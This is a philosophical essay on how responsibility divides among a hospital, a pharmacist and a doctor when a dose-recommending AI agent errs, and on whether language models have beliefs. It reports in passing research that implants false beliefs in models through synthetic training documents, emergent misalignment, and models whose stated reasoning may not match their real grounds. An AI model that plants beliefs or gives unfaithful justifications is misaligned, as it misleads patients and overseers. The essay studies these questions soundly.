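# Who is responsible when people act on the recommendations of an AI agent that believes nothing

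## Who is involved when an AI agent makes a recommendation and harm follows?

An AI agent that recommends a drug dose, a refund decision or a verdict on a job application does not, on the usual view, believe what it recommends, and it cannot be punished. If someone follows its advice and the advice is wrong, it cannot share the blame for the harm as a human adviser could. Any responsibility must then fall on people and organisations: those who decided to use the software, those who checked it, and those who followed its recommendation. Moral philosophers and legal scholars disagree about how responsibility divides among them and whether some of it goes missing.

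### Recommendations and actions

An AI agent is software built on an AI model, now usually a language model, that pursues a task over several steps and makes recommendations or takes actions. There is no agreed definition. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a Singapore regulator's guidance for organisations using agents, lists some independent planning, decision-making and action over multiple steps towards a user's goal as common features. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compared seven definitions from computer science and found four common properties: autonomy (acting without step-by-step direction), efficacy (the ability to change its surroundings), the complexity of its goals, and generality. The list doesn't include mental states. They point out that a robot can cross a room and do complicated things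 in it without having beliefs about the room that resemble a person's. Software can therefore be called an agent whether or not it believes anything.

A recommendation tells a person what to do or believe and leaves the act to that person. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a medical system that suggests diagnoses for a physician to review with one that administers treatment itself through connected devices. The "secretary agent", the running example in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), also acts unaided. It drafts replies, schedules meetings and turns down requests, handling dozens of items an hour, and its output takes effect without anyone intervening.

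Many agents both recommend and act. A dosing agent may fetch laboratory results on its own before it recommends anything, and the same software may recommend in one hospital and act in another, depending on its permissions. IMDA grades these arrangements by how much the human does, from "agent proposes, human operates", where a person reviews and approves every action, to "agent operates, human observes", where any review comes afterwards.

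An agent that acts only through people can still cause harm. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score efficacy from 0 to 5, and an agent with middling influence that works only through human intermediaries scores 3, the same as an agent with small powers over physical objects. The scale is offered as a rule of thumb, but it fits common sense, since a system that recommends doses to every doctor in a hospital can do a lot of damage without giving any drugs itself. Responsibility is different when an agent only makes recommendations, because there is always a person who could have refused to follow them.

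### A hospital, a pharmacist and a doctor

Suppose a hospital's medicines committee authorises an agent to recommend drug doses. The agent checks each patient's record for weight, test results and other drugs, then puts a dose on the doctor's screen. A pharmacist checks a sample of one in twenty recommendations. A doctor prescribes the recommended dose of an antibiotic that leaves the body through the kidneys. The patient's kidneys work poorly, so the dose is too high for her, and she loses part of her hearing. Her case was not in the pharmacist's sample.

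Nobody lied, and the software ran as its developer built it, but a small share of the doses it recommends are too high. The natural starting assumption, though a contested one, is that the agent held no view about the dose.

The developer is the company that built the system. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. Through its committee, the hospital is also the authoriser, meaning the person or organisation that decides an agent may be used for a purpose and sets its limits. The pharmacist is the monitor, whose job is to check the agent's outputs and to stop or correct them. The doctor is the person who acts, meaning whoever carries out a recommendation or relies on it.

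One organisation or person may fill several of these roles. A hospital that builds its own agent is both developer and deployer. IMDA describes how the accounting and consulting firm PwC divided the work on an agentic system that drafts parts of its internal reports in Singapore. A "use case owner" confirms that the purpose is legitimate, an in-house unit builds the system and monitors it for changes, and the specialists who will use each draft must review it first. Those specialists therefore both monitor the system and act on its output. In a one-doctor clinic, the doctor might choose the agent, spot-check it and sign the prescriptions.

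The roles are still worth distinguishing because each gives a different chance to prevent the injury. Months earlier, the committee could have withheld permission for patients with weak kidneys. The pharmacist could have noticed a run of high doses, and the doctor could have read one more line of the record.

### Four senses of being responsible

Each of them helped to cause the injury, and so did the agent. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) defines a cause as a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. If the authorisation, the gap in the sampling, the recommendation or the signature had been missing, the remaining conditions would not have sufficed. But someone can cause harm without being at fault. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, a person flips a switch and causes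 an explosion that she had no reason to expect. It may well be wrong to blame her.

People also use "responsibility" for both a duty to prevent harm and blame once harm has happened. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the first prospective (the responsibilities that come with a role) and the second retrospective (judging a person for what she did). What a person can be blamed for depends largely on what it was her job to guard against. But harm can happen without any failure of duty, as when a pharmacist does her job properly and a patient on her ward is still injured. Porter and colleagues add that a duty must be reasonably clear and feasible before anyone can fairly assign it to a person, and that an AI system has only tasks, not duties, since on the standard view it is neither a moral agent nor a legal person.

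After the harm, four questions arise about each person, and they can have different answers.

Attributability is responsibility for a decision that expresses one's own judgement. The prescription is attributable to the doctor because she considered the matter, however briefly, and signed. Answerability is the duty to give reasons for a decision to those entitled to ask, here the patient above all. Accountability means being open to blame, sanctions or demands for repair. It requires more than attributability because it is unfair to blame someone who could not reasonably have done better. Liability is a legal duty to pay, repair the harm or undergo punishment.

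| | Duty before the harm | Decision attributable to them | What they may have to explain | What would justify blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital (authoriser) | Test the agent, set its limits, staff the checking | Allowing the agent to recommend doses for patients like this one | Why it judged the agent good enough | Skimped testing, or known errors left alone |
| Pharmacist (monitor) | Check the sample with care and report patterns | How she checked and what she let pass | Why nothing in the sample alarmed her | Waving recommendations through |
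| Doctor (person who acts) | Judge whether the dose suits the patient | Prescribing it | Why she relied on the agent in this case | Signing without a look at the kidney results |

People can owe an explanation even when they have done nothing wrong. The hospital may have tested the agent well and set sensible limits, but the patient can still reasonably ask why the hospital let software recommend her dose. Baum and colleagues go further and defend a "strict" answerability that holds regardless of fault. They argue that whoever sets an agent to work could have taken precautions earlier.

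An employer can be liable for an employee's carelessness even if the employer did nothing wrong, so the hospital may have to pay compensation for the doctor's mistake. There is little law on exactly how to divide responsibility, and according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), no court has yet divided it between the party an AI agent works for and the person who reviews what the agent does.

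Philosophers disagree about whether the moral senses of responsibility are distinct. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that they are. One of his cases is a mother who cannot stop caring for her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. Her caring reflects on her as a person, but it would be pointless to demand that she justify it, so it is attributable to her even though she is not answerable for it. Smith (2012), in a reply with the same main title, doubts the example. A mother who gave the boy up at birth would presumably not care about him in this way, which suggests that the caring rests on reasons drawn from a shared history. For Smith, answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, and accountability is what we call it when someone has broken an obligation to others. She admits she sees no way to settle their disagreement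 over such cases.

The distinction between attributability and answerability matters little in the hospital case. Authorising, sampling and prescribing are all decisions that people make for reasons, so the committee, the pharmacist and the doctor can explain anything attributable to them. Smith too allows that a person may be answerable for a decision without being blameworthy, if the decision broke no moral norm.

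### Control, knowledge and the missing belief

Philosophers usually give two conditions for praise or blame, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) presents them as each necessary and together sufficient. The control condition requires that the person had enough control over, or freedom in, what she did. The knowledge condition requires that her state of mind was such that others can properly hold her to account for the act and its consequences. For AI, Porter and colleagues take these conditions to mean that the person acted voluntarily and without undue pressure, did not act in ignorance, and could reasonably have foreseen what would follow. For blame, they add that she fell short of a moral duty or of a standard of care that others could reasonably expect of her.

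The doctor clearly had control over the dose, unless the hospital allows her only four minutes per patient and has a manager question every departure from the agent's recommendation. She did not know that the dose was too high, but the kidney results were in the record, so the question is whether she should have known. The pharmacist controlled only the cases in her sample, which did not include this one. The hospital decided whether to run the agent, and it knew, or could have found out, that some fraction of the recommendations would be wrong, though not which. The doctor therefore had the most control over this dose, but she perhaps knew the least about how often the agent errs. The committee that had the error rate took no part in the prescription.

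An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) bears indirectly on the control condition. People oversaw an AI system with the help of a support tool that limited which interventions they could make. Participants who had only one available action felt less morally responsible when a crash occurred, but their judgements of how responsible the AI and its developer were did not change. Feeling less responsible does not prove that they were less responsible. But the result suggests that a person can be assigned to monitor an AI system without having the control they were put there to exercise.

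When nobody foresaw a harm, there may be no one who met either condition at the moment of injury. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, accepts that this sometimes happens and argues that responsibility then traces back to the people who decided to delegate to the machine. Others conclude that there can be a responsibility gap, where someone ought to be responsible for a harm but nobody meets the conditions.

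The agent's lack of belief makes all this harder, as a comparison with a human adviser shows. Suppose a specialist had telephoned the doctor and recommended the same dose. After the injury, the patient's family could ask her what she had believed about the kidneys and why, and the verdict on her would depend on what had been in her mind. If she believed the dose was right and had good grounds, she made an honest mistake. If she believed it because she had not read the results, she was careless. If she did not believe it and said it to get off the telephone, that was a kind of deceit.

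None of them fits an agent that has no view. It was neither honest nor insincere about the dose, and if carelessness means failing to take care that one could have taken, it was not careless either. The knowledge condition does not apply, because it concerns what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* calls an epistemic property of the one we hold responsible, and by assumption the agent has none of the relevant sort. Anyone can ask the agent for an explanation, but IMDA warns that the reasoning a model writes out may not faithfully describe what produced its action. Baum and colleagues make a related point about delegation: a manager can ask a subordinate whether she sees why something matters, and correct her if she does not, but nothing guarantees that such a conversation with an agent will change how it behaves. Blaming an agent raises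 the same difficulty. On an influential account by the philosopher Gary Watson, to blame someone is to address a moral demand to her, which makes sense only if she can understand it.

Few people want to blame software, so the agent's lack of belief matters mainly because it changes the doctor's position. When she follows a specialist, she can say, often fairly, that she relied on someone who had looked at the case and formed a judgement, and some of the responsibility moves to that person. There is no such person when she follows the agent. The committee believed that the agent was accurate on the whole, and the pharmacist believed that the sample looked sound. It is quite possible that before the doctor signed, nobody had concluded from this patient's own case that the dose was right.

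## Does the agent really believe nothing, and would it matter if it did?

The hospital case rested on the assumption that the dosing agent had no view about the antibiotic. Whether that is true depends on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that too. Some think a belief is an inner state that represents the world as being a certain way and guides its owner's actions. Others think having a belief means behaving in a way that people can best explain and predict by attributing one. Still others treat belief as a commitment, so that someone who believes the dose is right has to defend that belief when challenged and give it up if the defence fails.

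A doctor normally has beliefs whether beliefs are inner states, patterns in behaviour or commitments, so it rarely matters which account is correct. An agent built on a language model might fit one account and not the others. If beliefs are inner states, researchers have to look inside the model, because it could produce the right words without any such state. If beliefs are patterns in behaviour, a model has them when its answers and decisions fit together well enough, whatever produces them. If beliefs are commitments of the kind the philosopher Robert Brandom describes, whether the agent has them depends on its standing among people who ask for reasons. An agent that writes a justification on request, and loses nothing if the justification is bad, has committed itself to very little.

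### A test for beliefs inside a model

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed four conditions that something inside a model should meet before anyone calls it belief-like. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer turns every word into a long list of numbers. Researchers usually look for candidate beliefs with a probe, a small separate program trained to sort true sentences from false ones using only those numbers. A probe can sort well by detecting something other than what the model takes to be true, so the conditions require more than accurate sorting.

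The accuracy condition does require a representation to sort true sentences from false ones well, on questions where the model ought to know the answer. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why a model performs well, which a mostly wrong representation could not do. But on any usable set of test sentences, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. In earlier work, the same two philosophers took probes that another team had trained on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" and tested them on negations like "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, roughly what guessing would give.

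Coherence requires the readings to fit together. A model that represents "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true should also represent "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. This test is weak on its own, because properties of sentences other than truth are coherent too, such as being believed by most Westerners.

Uniformity requires one method of reading the model's beliefs to work across subjects, from city locations to job applicants. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this is partly for the investigator's benefit. But without it, researchers could not identify the model's belief about a question whose answer they don't know, such as whether a dose is safe for an unusual patient.

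The last condition is that the model uses the representation to produce its output. Suppose someone asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, and it recommends the umbrella. Researchers then alter the numbers so that the model represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If it now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation.

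All four conditions come in degrees. To meet them, the dosing agent would need a representation of whether a dose is safe. This representation would have to be accurate in easy cases, stay the same when a case is reworded, and work for every kind of drug. Altering it would also have to change the recommended dose. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model has such a representation.

### What researchers have found inside models

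Uniformity has caused the most trouble. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four fairly small models. In the 32-layer model they examined most closely, probes trained on simple statements about cities sorted such statements almost perfectly from the fourth layer on. But between the fourth and tenth layers, they classified negated statements almost exactly backwards, probably because they were responding to the form of the sentence. By the middle layers, they handled both kinds. For arithmetic and for counting over longer lists, the signal appeared only in later layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that such signals are reliable mainly for recalled facts and become unreliable when the model has to compute and store intermediate results. Adjusting a dose for weight and kidney function is much more like arithmetic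 than like recalling a fact.

The readings can also change within a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes replaying prewritten dialogues to a model, including one in which it ends up describing itself as a god. The readings for general facts stayed roughly stable, but those for questions tied to the dialogue flipped, so that factual answers registered as non-factual. *Representations in Motion* (2026) reports a similar shift in a model's middle layers when the prompt instructs it to lie. Either the model's beliefs changed in these experiments or the probe stopped measuring them, and we can't tell which from the probe alone.

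Role-play separates what a model outputs from what it represents. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin. They then probed how the models represented false statements that people of the time believed, such as that light travels through an aether. On their scale, 0 is the average reading for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. After training on 300 in-character answers, Llama 3.3 70B kept to the character's identity 98% of the time, but the readings for the period's false beliefs moved only 0.05 towards true. When a challenger asked whether it was sure, the model stood by those beliefs 14% of the time.

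Other kinds of training produced larger shifts. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained a written account of the character's worldview into the model, the shift was 0.12 and the model defended the falsehoods 62% of the time. Models with "emergent misalignment", in which narrow training leads to broadly harmful answers, shifted by 0.28 on falsehoods about historical atrocities and the people behind them.

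In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to change what a model takes to be true. One false claim they used was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. A persuasive prompt got the model to use the wrong temperature in related tasks, but the model often gave up the claim when argued with. Training on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the claim as true worked much better. Models trained this way applied such claims in tasks that were only indirectly related, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, and mostly kept to them through a four-turn debate with another model. The method was less reliable for claims that contradict basic science, such as a wrong law of gravity.

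Standard probes also classified all but the most outlandish prompted falsehoods as true, even though the model dropped them easily. So a probe result alone doesn't establish that the model believes a claim. Slocum and colleagues trained stricter probes to find any difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. These detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones implanted through documents.

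Together these experiments make it hard to argue that nothing inside a model resembles a belief. They fall well short of showing that a dosing agent has a belief about a particular patient. The largest model these three teams probed dates from 2024, and nobody has shown that a model uses the same representation of truth in every subject.

### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

The evidence from behaviour is clearer. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single inferred number could predict what a model would do. One of their tasks was close to the hospital case. They gave models the records of 500 people from a US health survey and asked each model 16 questions about each person. Some questions asked how likely the person was to have chronic kidney disease. Others asked whether to test for it, sometimes stating how bad a mistake would be or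 framing the choice as a bet.

If the model has something like a belief about a patient, one number should lie behind all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder call it z and let it run from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease). For a yes-or-no decision j, they assume that

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z, with β above zero.

Each question has its own α and β, which are the same for every patient, and each patient has their own z. The higher z is, the more likely the model is to recommend a test. The researchers inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. These predictions would fail if the model only reacted to the wording of each question.

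For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time across kidney screening, a deduction game and forecasts of social science experiments, where chance would give 50%. Weaker models did much worse and were more easily swayed by wording. For example, a bet that wins two points or loses one is worth taking whenever the chance of winning is above a third, so it should lead to the same choices as an instruction to act when the probability is above 33%. But weaker models often required a higher probability when the choice was framed as a bet. Such effects were largely absent in the strongest models.

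Smolin and Wilder also asked whether such a belief belongs to the software as a whole or to one run of it. They had two models reason about the same case several times and then asked for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers depended on the reasoning that preceded them. If these are beliefs, two doctors who enter the same patient's record might get recommendations from runs that believe different things.

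In 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that anyone could find stable beliefs from behaviour alone, partly because language models did little besides produce text. These results weaken that doubt, though they cover single decisions and not the longer tasks agents carry out. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept every prediction and still deny that the models believe anything.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend a far stronger claim, that systems like ChatGPT have beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions in the full sense. They start by observing that such a system answers questions and makes suggestions, then infer the mental states this requires. Answering a question requires knowledge, and knowledge requires belief. They leave consciousness aside, and they don't think errors disqualify the systems, since people make errors too.

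Herrmann and Levinstein reject the argument that a language model believes nothing because it only predicts which words come next. They say this confuses a system's goal with how the system achieves it. Evolution favoured humans who left descendants, and keeping track of the truth was one way to do that. Tracking the truth could likewise help a model predict words.

Role-play provides a better reply, because by Sturgeon and colleagues' measures a model can answer as Darwin without representing the answers as true. Giving an answer therefore doesn't always mean believing it. Cappelen and Dever could fairly respond that actors do the same, and nobody concludes that people in general believe nothing. But someone then has to tell performances from sincere answers, and with a language model that requires the same probes and challenges whose results are still mixed.

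### What a company can do without

If beliefs are patterns in behaviour, capable models probably do have some, at least in narrow decisions. If beliefs are inner states, whether the agent has any is an open question. If they are commitments, it still seems to have none. How much this matters for responsibility depends on what belief contributes to responsibility. A believer can know what she is doing, speak sincerely or insincerely, act on an intention, and give her reasons. Companies are a useful comparison because people hold them responsible without supposing that they have an inner life.

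In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List argues that some organisations are agents in their own right. He says economists cannot explain what firms do without attributing goals and beliefs to them, which gives us a provisional reason to think the firms really have them. A group can even hold a view that no member holds. Suppose the hospital's medicines committee has three members and will authorise the dosing agent only if it is accurate, the pharmacists can check it, and the doctors have time to read the records. Each member doubts a different one of these conditions. When they vote on each condition separately, all three pass by two votes to one, so the committee authorises the agent, although each member alone would have refused.

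The hospital's intention to use the agent therefore lies in its procedures and votes, and its knowledge can likewise lie in its records. List asks only that a responsible agent have the information it needs to assess its choices, or reasonable access to it. A hospital with error reports in its files meets that condition even if nobody has read them all. The dosing agent might meet it too, since the kidney results were in the record it checked.

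Sincerity is harder to judge in an agent than in a hospital. If the hospital tells patients that the agent is safe while the hospital's own logs show otherwise, people can compare the two and call the statement dishonest. To judge the agent the same way, they would have to compare its recommendation with its internal representations, and that comparison is only as reliable as the probe used to read them.

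Companies and AI agents differ most in how they give reasons. List uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's word "conversable" for an agent that others can challenge with moral reasons and that responds to them. Companies can do this through compliance departments and ethics committees. One objection is that companies get this ability from the people who work for them, and software contains no people. List replies that it doesn't matter how an agent becomes conversable, which seems right in principle. But a patient who complains to the hospital can reach people who understand the complaint and can change the policy, while the reasons an AI agent gives may not be its real ones. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that a model that interviews job candidates might rely on race or gender while justifying its recommendations on other grounds.

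A company also has something to lose. List discusses the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level, but the courts held nobody responsible to a fitting extent. List argues that if the law had treated the company itself as responsible, legal penalties could have targeted its money or its permission to operate. Such penalties don't require the company to feel anything. An agent with excellent beliefs but no assets and no lasting identity would be harder to hold to account than the ferry company.

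### Making the agent itself answerable

Some writers would give AI systems the capacities they lack for being held responsible. List proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or their legal representatives take on full responsibility. To be fit, a system would need knowledge, control and moral agency, the capacity to judge what is right and act on that judgement. He suggests that developers might build in moral agency through explicit rules, which are easier to verify, or through training on examples of moral decisions, which may capture such decisions better. Assets or insurance would back the arrangement. Where moral agency is unrealistic, he falls back on strict liability, which doesn't require the agent to be responsible and makes owners or operators pay for harm even if they were not at fault.

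In 2017, a European Parliament report recommended that the European Commission explore a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would be responsible for repairing damage they caused. Critics objected that manufacturers were trying to escape responsibility for their machines. List answers that a company's legal personhood doesn't excuse its directors, and that people who operate, authorise or design an AI system would likewise remain responsible for their part. But shareholders usually lose no more than they invested when a company fails, and an owner could limit her losses in the same way by setting up a risky agent as a separate legal person with very little money.

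In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a more flexible approach, treating personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies assign because it is useful. These can be assigned separately, so an AI system could face sanctions or make contracts without having a vote, and nobody would first need to decide whether it is conscious. They draw on maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and have it sold to pay a claim when its owners are out of reach. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, a court could seize its operating funds or "arrest" its software.

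The idea is appealing for such an ownerless agent. It is less useful in the hospital's case, because the patient can find the hospital and sue it. Seizing one copy of a piece of software might also take almost nothing from anyone, since software is easy to copy, whereas a ship is valuable and exists only once. Leibo and colleagues recognise that a court needs something stable to address, and they suggest registration or a cryptographic identity. A registry would still have to decide whether the name belongs to the model, the agent or a particular run.

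List's own argument contains a deeper objection. Few people may be responsible for the enormous damage a hurricane does, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the hurricane is responsible merely because that would fill the gap. Leibo and colleagues would answer that communities confer personhood, so there is no hidden fact to get wrong. That answer is persuasive about liability, since a fund can pay compensation whatever the agent is like inside, but much less persuasive about blame, since a new status would not help software understand a moral demand.

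### Human duties towards a patient if the agent has beliefs

If better tests showed that the dosing agent did believe the dose was right for this patient, then the agent would have reached a conclusion about her case before the doctor signed. The doctor would then have reason to ask how confident the agent was. For the best models in Smolin and Wilder's experiments, a single stated probability captured over 90% of what could be predicted from all their other answers. The doctor would still have to look at the kidney results, because a confident belief can be wrong.

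If the pharmacist and the hospital could tell when the agent recommended a dose that it represented as unsafe, they would have a new duty to look for such cases and stop the recommendations. The developer would have to take more care over what it implants in training, since Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that argument may not remove a plausible falsehood later. Nobody would owe the agent anything merely because it had beliefs, at least on List's view, which holds that an entity can matter in its own right only if it is conscious or has the potential to be.

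Even if the agent had beliefs, the hospital would still have to explain its own decisions, test the agent, limit its use and have staff check its recommendations. It owes the patient these duties because the agent can injure her and the hospital can reduce that risk. Hospitals owe patients the same care when they employ human pharmacists, who do have beliefs.

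## Who stands behind a recommendation that the agent cannot vouch for?

A specialist who recommends a dose over the telephone vouches for it, taking responsibility for whether it is sound. The dosing agent can't do that. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that this matters before anyone is hurt, because the agent's recommendation gives the doctor no good reason to prescribe the dose unless some person accepts responsibility for it.

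### From responsibility to assertion

Sparrow and Flenady start from a claim that most writers on the ethics of AI accept, that nobody can hold a machine morally responsible for what it does. Some accept it because machines have no mental states, others because machines are only tools. Sparrow and Flenady argue instead that it makes sense to hold someone responsible only if we can imagine her feeling remorse. We tell remorse from mere irritation by a person's face, voice and body, so we couldn't tell whether something that looked like a filing cabinet was sorry. They admit that this is controversial, but any other reason for denying that machines are responsible would support their argument equally well.

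Brandom's idea of commitment covers assertions as well as beliefs. Someone who asserts a claim commits herself to defending it and to whatever follows from it. If she says that a coin is pure copper, she is committed to its conducting electricity and to its not being aluminium. She is also committed to acting accordingly. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but doesn't grab a favourite toy and run. The child has said the words without grasping what they commit a speaker to. Adults who assert things carelessly face criticism, and people may stop listening to them. In professions such as medicine, they can also face formal punishment.

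If asserting something means taking on a commitment that others can hold you to, and nobody can hold a machine to anything, then machines do not assert and their outputs are not testimony. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that these outputs give nobody a reason to believe or do anything unless a person vouches for them. When nobody is in a position to do so, there is what they call a testimony gap.

They think people overlook this gap because someone has nearly always vouched for a machine before we use it. The gap also gets less attention than machines that act. The debate about autonomous weapons focuses on machines that kill, which draws attention away from the decision about whom to kill. Software that only listed targets would be just as troubling if soldiers routinely attacked them.

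Both of the argument's premises can be challenged. List thinks developers might one day build systems that are fit to be held responsible. Brandom's account of assertion is also only one of many. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) points out that many others tie assertion to presenting something as true, and that being informative is arguably part of what chatbots are for. Chatbots also behave like people who assert things. They usually defend a claim when a user challenges it, and they can explain it or take it back.

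The philosophers Butlin and Viebahn, whose objection Williams and Bayne discuss, don't think such behaviour is enough. They imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. The thermometer responds to complaints, but losing credibility isn't bad for it, so its users have not really sanctioned it. It would therefore be odd to say it had asserted the temperature.

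Williams and Bayne prefer to compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when a parent asks about her day. She has only some of the abilities that assertion requires, so they call what she does proto-assertion. This seems a fair description of chatbots, but someone else still needs to vouch for what they say. Parents will act at once if a toddler tells them her brother has swallowed a battery, but they won't hold her responsible if it isn't true.

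### The parrot and the thermometer

One objection is that people often learn from instruments. A thermometer vouches for nothing, yet a father who reads 38.2°C on it has good reason to think that his daughter has a fever. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller 2020) discusses a strong form of this objection from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, who holds that learning from other people is itself a way of learning from instruments. On his view, we rely on both speakers and gauges because they indicate the truth with some regularity, so it hardly matters whether the source asserts anything.

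Brandom answers with the example of a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. If the squawk reliably accompanies red things, a listener can infer from it that something red is nearby, as she could from a light sensor. When a person tells her that something is red, she can also use what he says as a premise in her own reasoning, because he has committed himself to it and to what follows from it.

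Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like a parrot's squawks. They grant that ChatGPT, unlike a parrot, can add that red things are coloured and not green, but they object that it can't stop at a red light or be responsible for failing to stop. Driverless cars do stop at red lights, so Sparrow and Flenady's argument has to rest on responsibility.

They also concede that a person may watch a machine's outputs over time, conclude that the outputs track something, and base her beliefs on them. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that an output is worthless unless someone vouches for it, because a correlation is evidence whether or not anyone takes responsibility for it. They answer that the person who draws the conclusion is responsible for it and can't blame the machine if it is wrong. That is true, but it is equally true of someone who works out a tree's age from its rings, and the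 rings are evidence without anyone vouching for them.

The position of people who can't check the machine themselves remains in dispute. The father could test his thermometer against two others, and then he wouldn't need anyone's word that it was accurate. The doctor can't test the dosing agent on thousands of patients, so she has to rely on someone who says it is accurate, and Sparrow and Flenady's argument is strong in her case. Freiman and Miller add that instruments don't stay accurate on their own. Even the standard second comes from a weighted average of several atomic clocks, none of them perfectly steady, and people recalibrate those that drift too far from the others. Almost any reliable instrument has people behind it who could answer questions about it.

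*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), which is mainly about what AI systems output about their own inner states, argues that anyone who relies on AI outputs to form beliefs and make decisions already treats those outputs as evidence, and should assess them consistently. This is good advice for a doctor deciding how far to trust the agent, but it doesn't give her anyone to go back to if the recommendation turns out to be wrong.

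Suppose the patient's family asks the hospital why anyone thought the dose was right. Saying that the agent recommended it would not answer the question. Sparrow and Flenady borrow a distinction from the philosopher John McDowell between a justification, which gives reasons for the claim, and an exculpation, which gives reasons not to blame the speaker. To justify the dose, the hospital would have to explain why it trusted the agent, for instance by producing test results for patients with weak kidneys. If the developer had lied about the tests, the hospital might have a strong exculpation but no justification.

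Vouching properly for an agent's recommendation takes both evidence and a person who will answer for it. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) separates the grounds for a machine's statement from responsibility for it. A certificate can set out grounds that people may contest without making anyone responsible, and accepting responsibility doesn't supply grounds. If a hospital's director signed a letter accepting responsibility for every dose an agent recommends, the doctor would still know no more about whether a particular dose was right.

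The agent's model learned from textbooks and articles by pharmacologists who stood behind their work, but *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) rejects the idea that their standing carries over to the agent. A language model inherits the products of people's testimony without becoming a party to it. The paper also predicts that training preserves the general patterns of a practice better than it preserves who made a claim or what would defeat it. If that is right, a model may easily learn the usual dose of a drug but lose the exception for patients with weak kidneys, which matters more.

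### Speaking for someone else

Perhaps the agent doesn't need to vouch for anything because it speaks for somebody who can. Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, applied the idea of proxy speech to machines, with law or convention assigning responsibility for what they produce. His model is a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. When she asks for it, the request is her father's. Similarly, a city council's spokesperson can announce that the council has approved a new bus station even if she voted against it.

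Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, develop the idea using the example of a police department. They first imagine Traffic I, a set of cameras that automatically sends letters. One letter informs a driver that he was doing 100 km/h where the limit was 80 and must pay 50 euros. Traffic I conveys information, but they doubt that it asserts anything, because nothing in its behaviour requires us to suppose it represents how things are.

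Green and Michel then replace it with RobotCops, which patrol the hard shoulder, monitor the weather and traffic, and stop speeding drivers. A RobotCop can ask drivers about their circumstances before choosing between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros. They think the best explanation of this behaviour would credit the robots with something like beliefs and objectives, though not with consciousness. As long as a RobotCop stays within the department's commitments, it performs speech acts on the department's behalf.

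Their first premise is that some machines produce sentences as proxies for a principal (the person or organisation the machine speaks for) and within that principal's commitments. Their second is that a machine that does this performs speech acts, even if it lacks the complicated intentions about a listener's state of mind that many philosophers have required of speakers. They conclude that some machines perform speech acts, meaning machines that people could build, since they knew of none in existence. The argument doesn't fit perfectly with their example, Traffic I, which they say meets the conditions for a speech act although they had doubted that it asserts anything. But this makes little difference to responsibility, because either way the driver who wants to dispute his fine has to take it up with the department.

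The idea of keeping within a principal's commitments is more important, and they explain it with taxes. If a state taxes income at 6%, it is already committed to demanding $3,000 from someone who earns $50,000, even if no official has thought about her yet. A tax collector who writes to her only puts that commitment into words. The same could be true of a dosing agent that applied the hospital's dosing rules. If the rules and a patient's test results fix the dose, the hospital is committed to that dose even if nobody there has looked at the patient's record. But an agent built on a language model may recommend a dose that no rule fixes, which makes it much less clear that the hospital was committed to it in advance. If the hospital's rules require smaller doses for patients with weak kidneys, the agent's recommendation in our case contradicted them.

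Williams and Bayne object that someone chatting with a general-purpose chatbot usually has no clear principal to turn to. Software generates each sentence, and no person has approved it or asked for it. They argue that proxy assertion works for the police only because the department has endorsed everything its machines produce. A hospital might have done the same, but many organisations deploy an agent and tell their staff to check whatever it recommends. A hospital that does this has at most told its doctors that the agent is worth consulting, without endorsing every dose it recommends.

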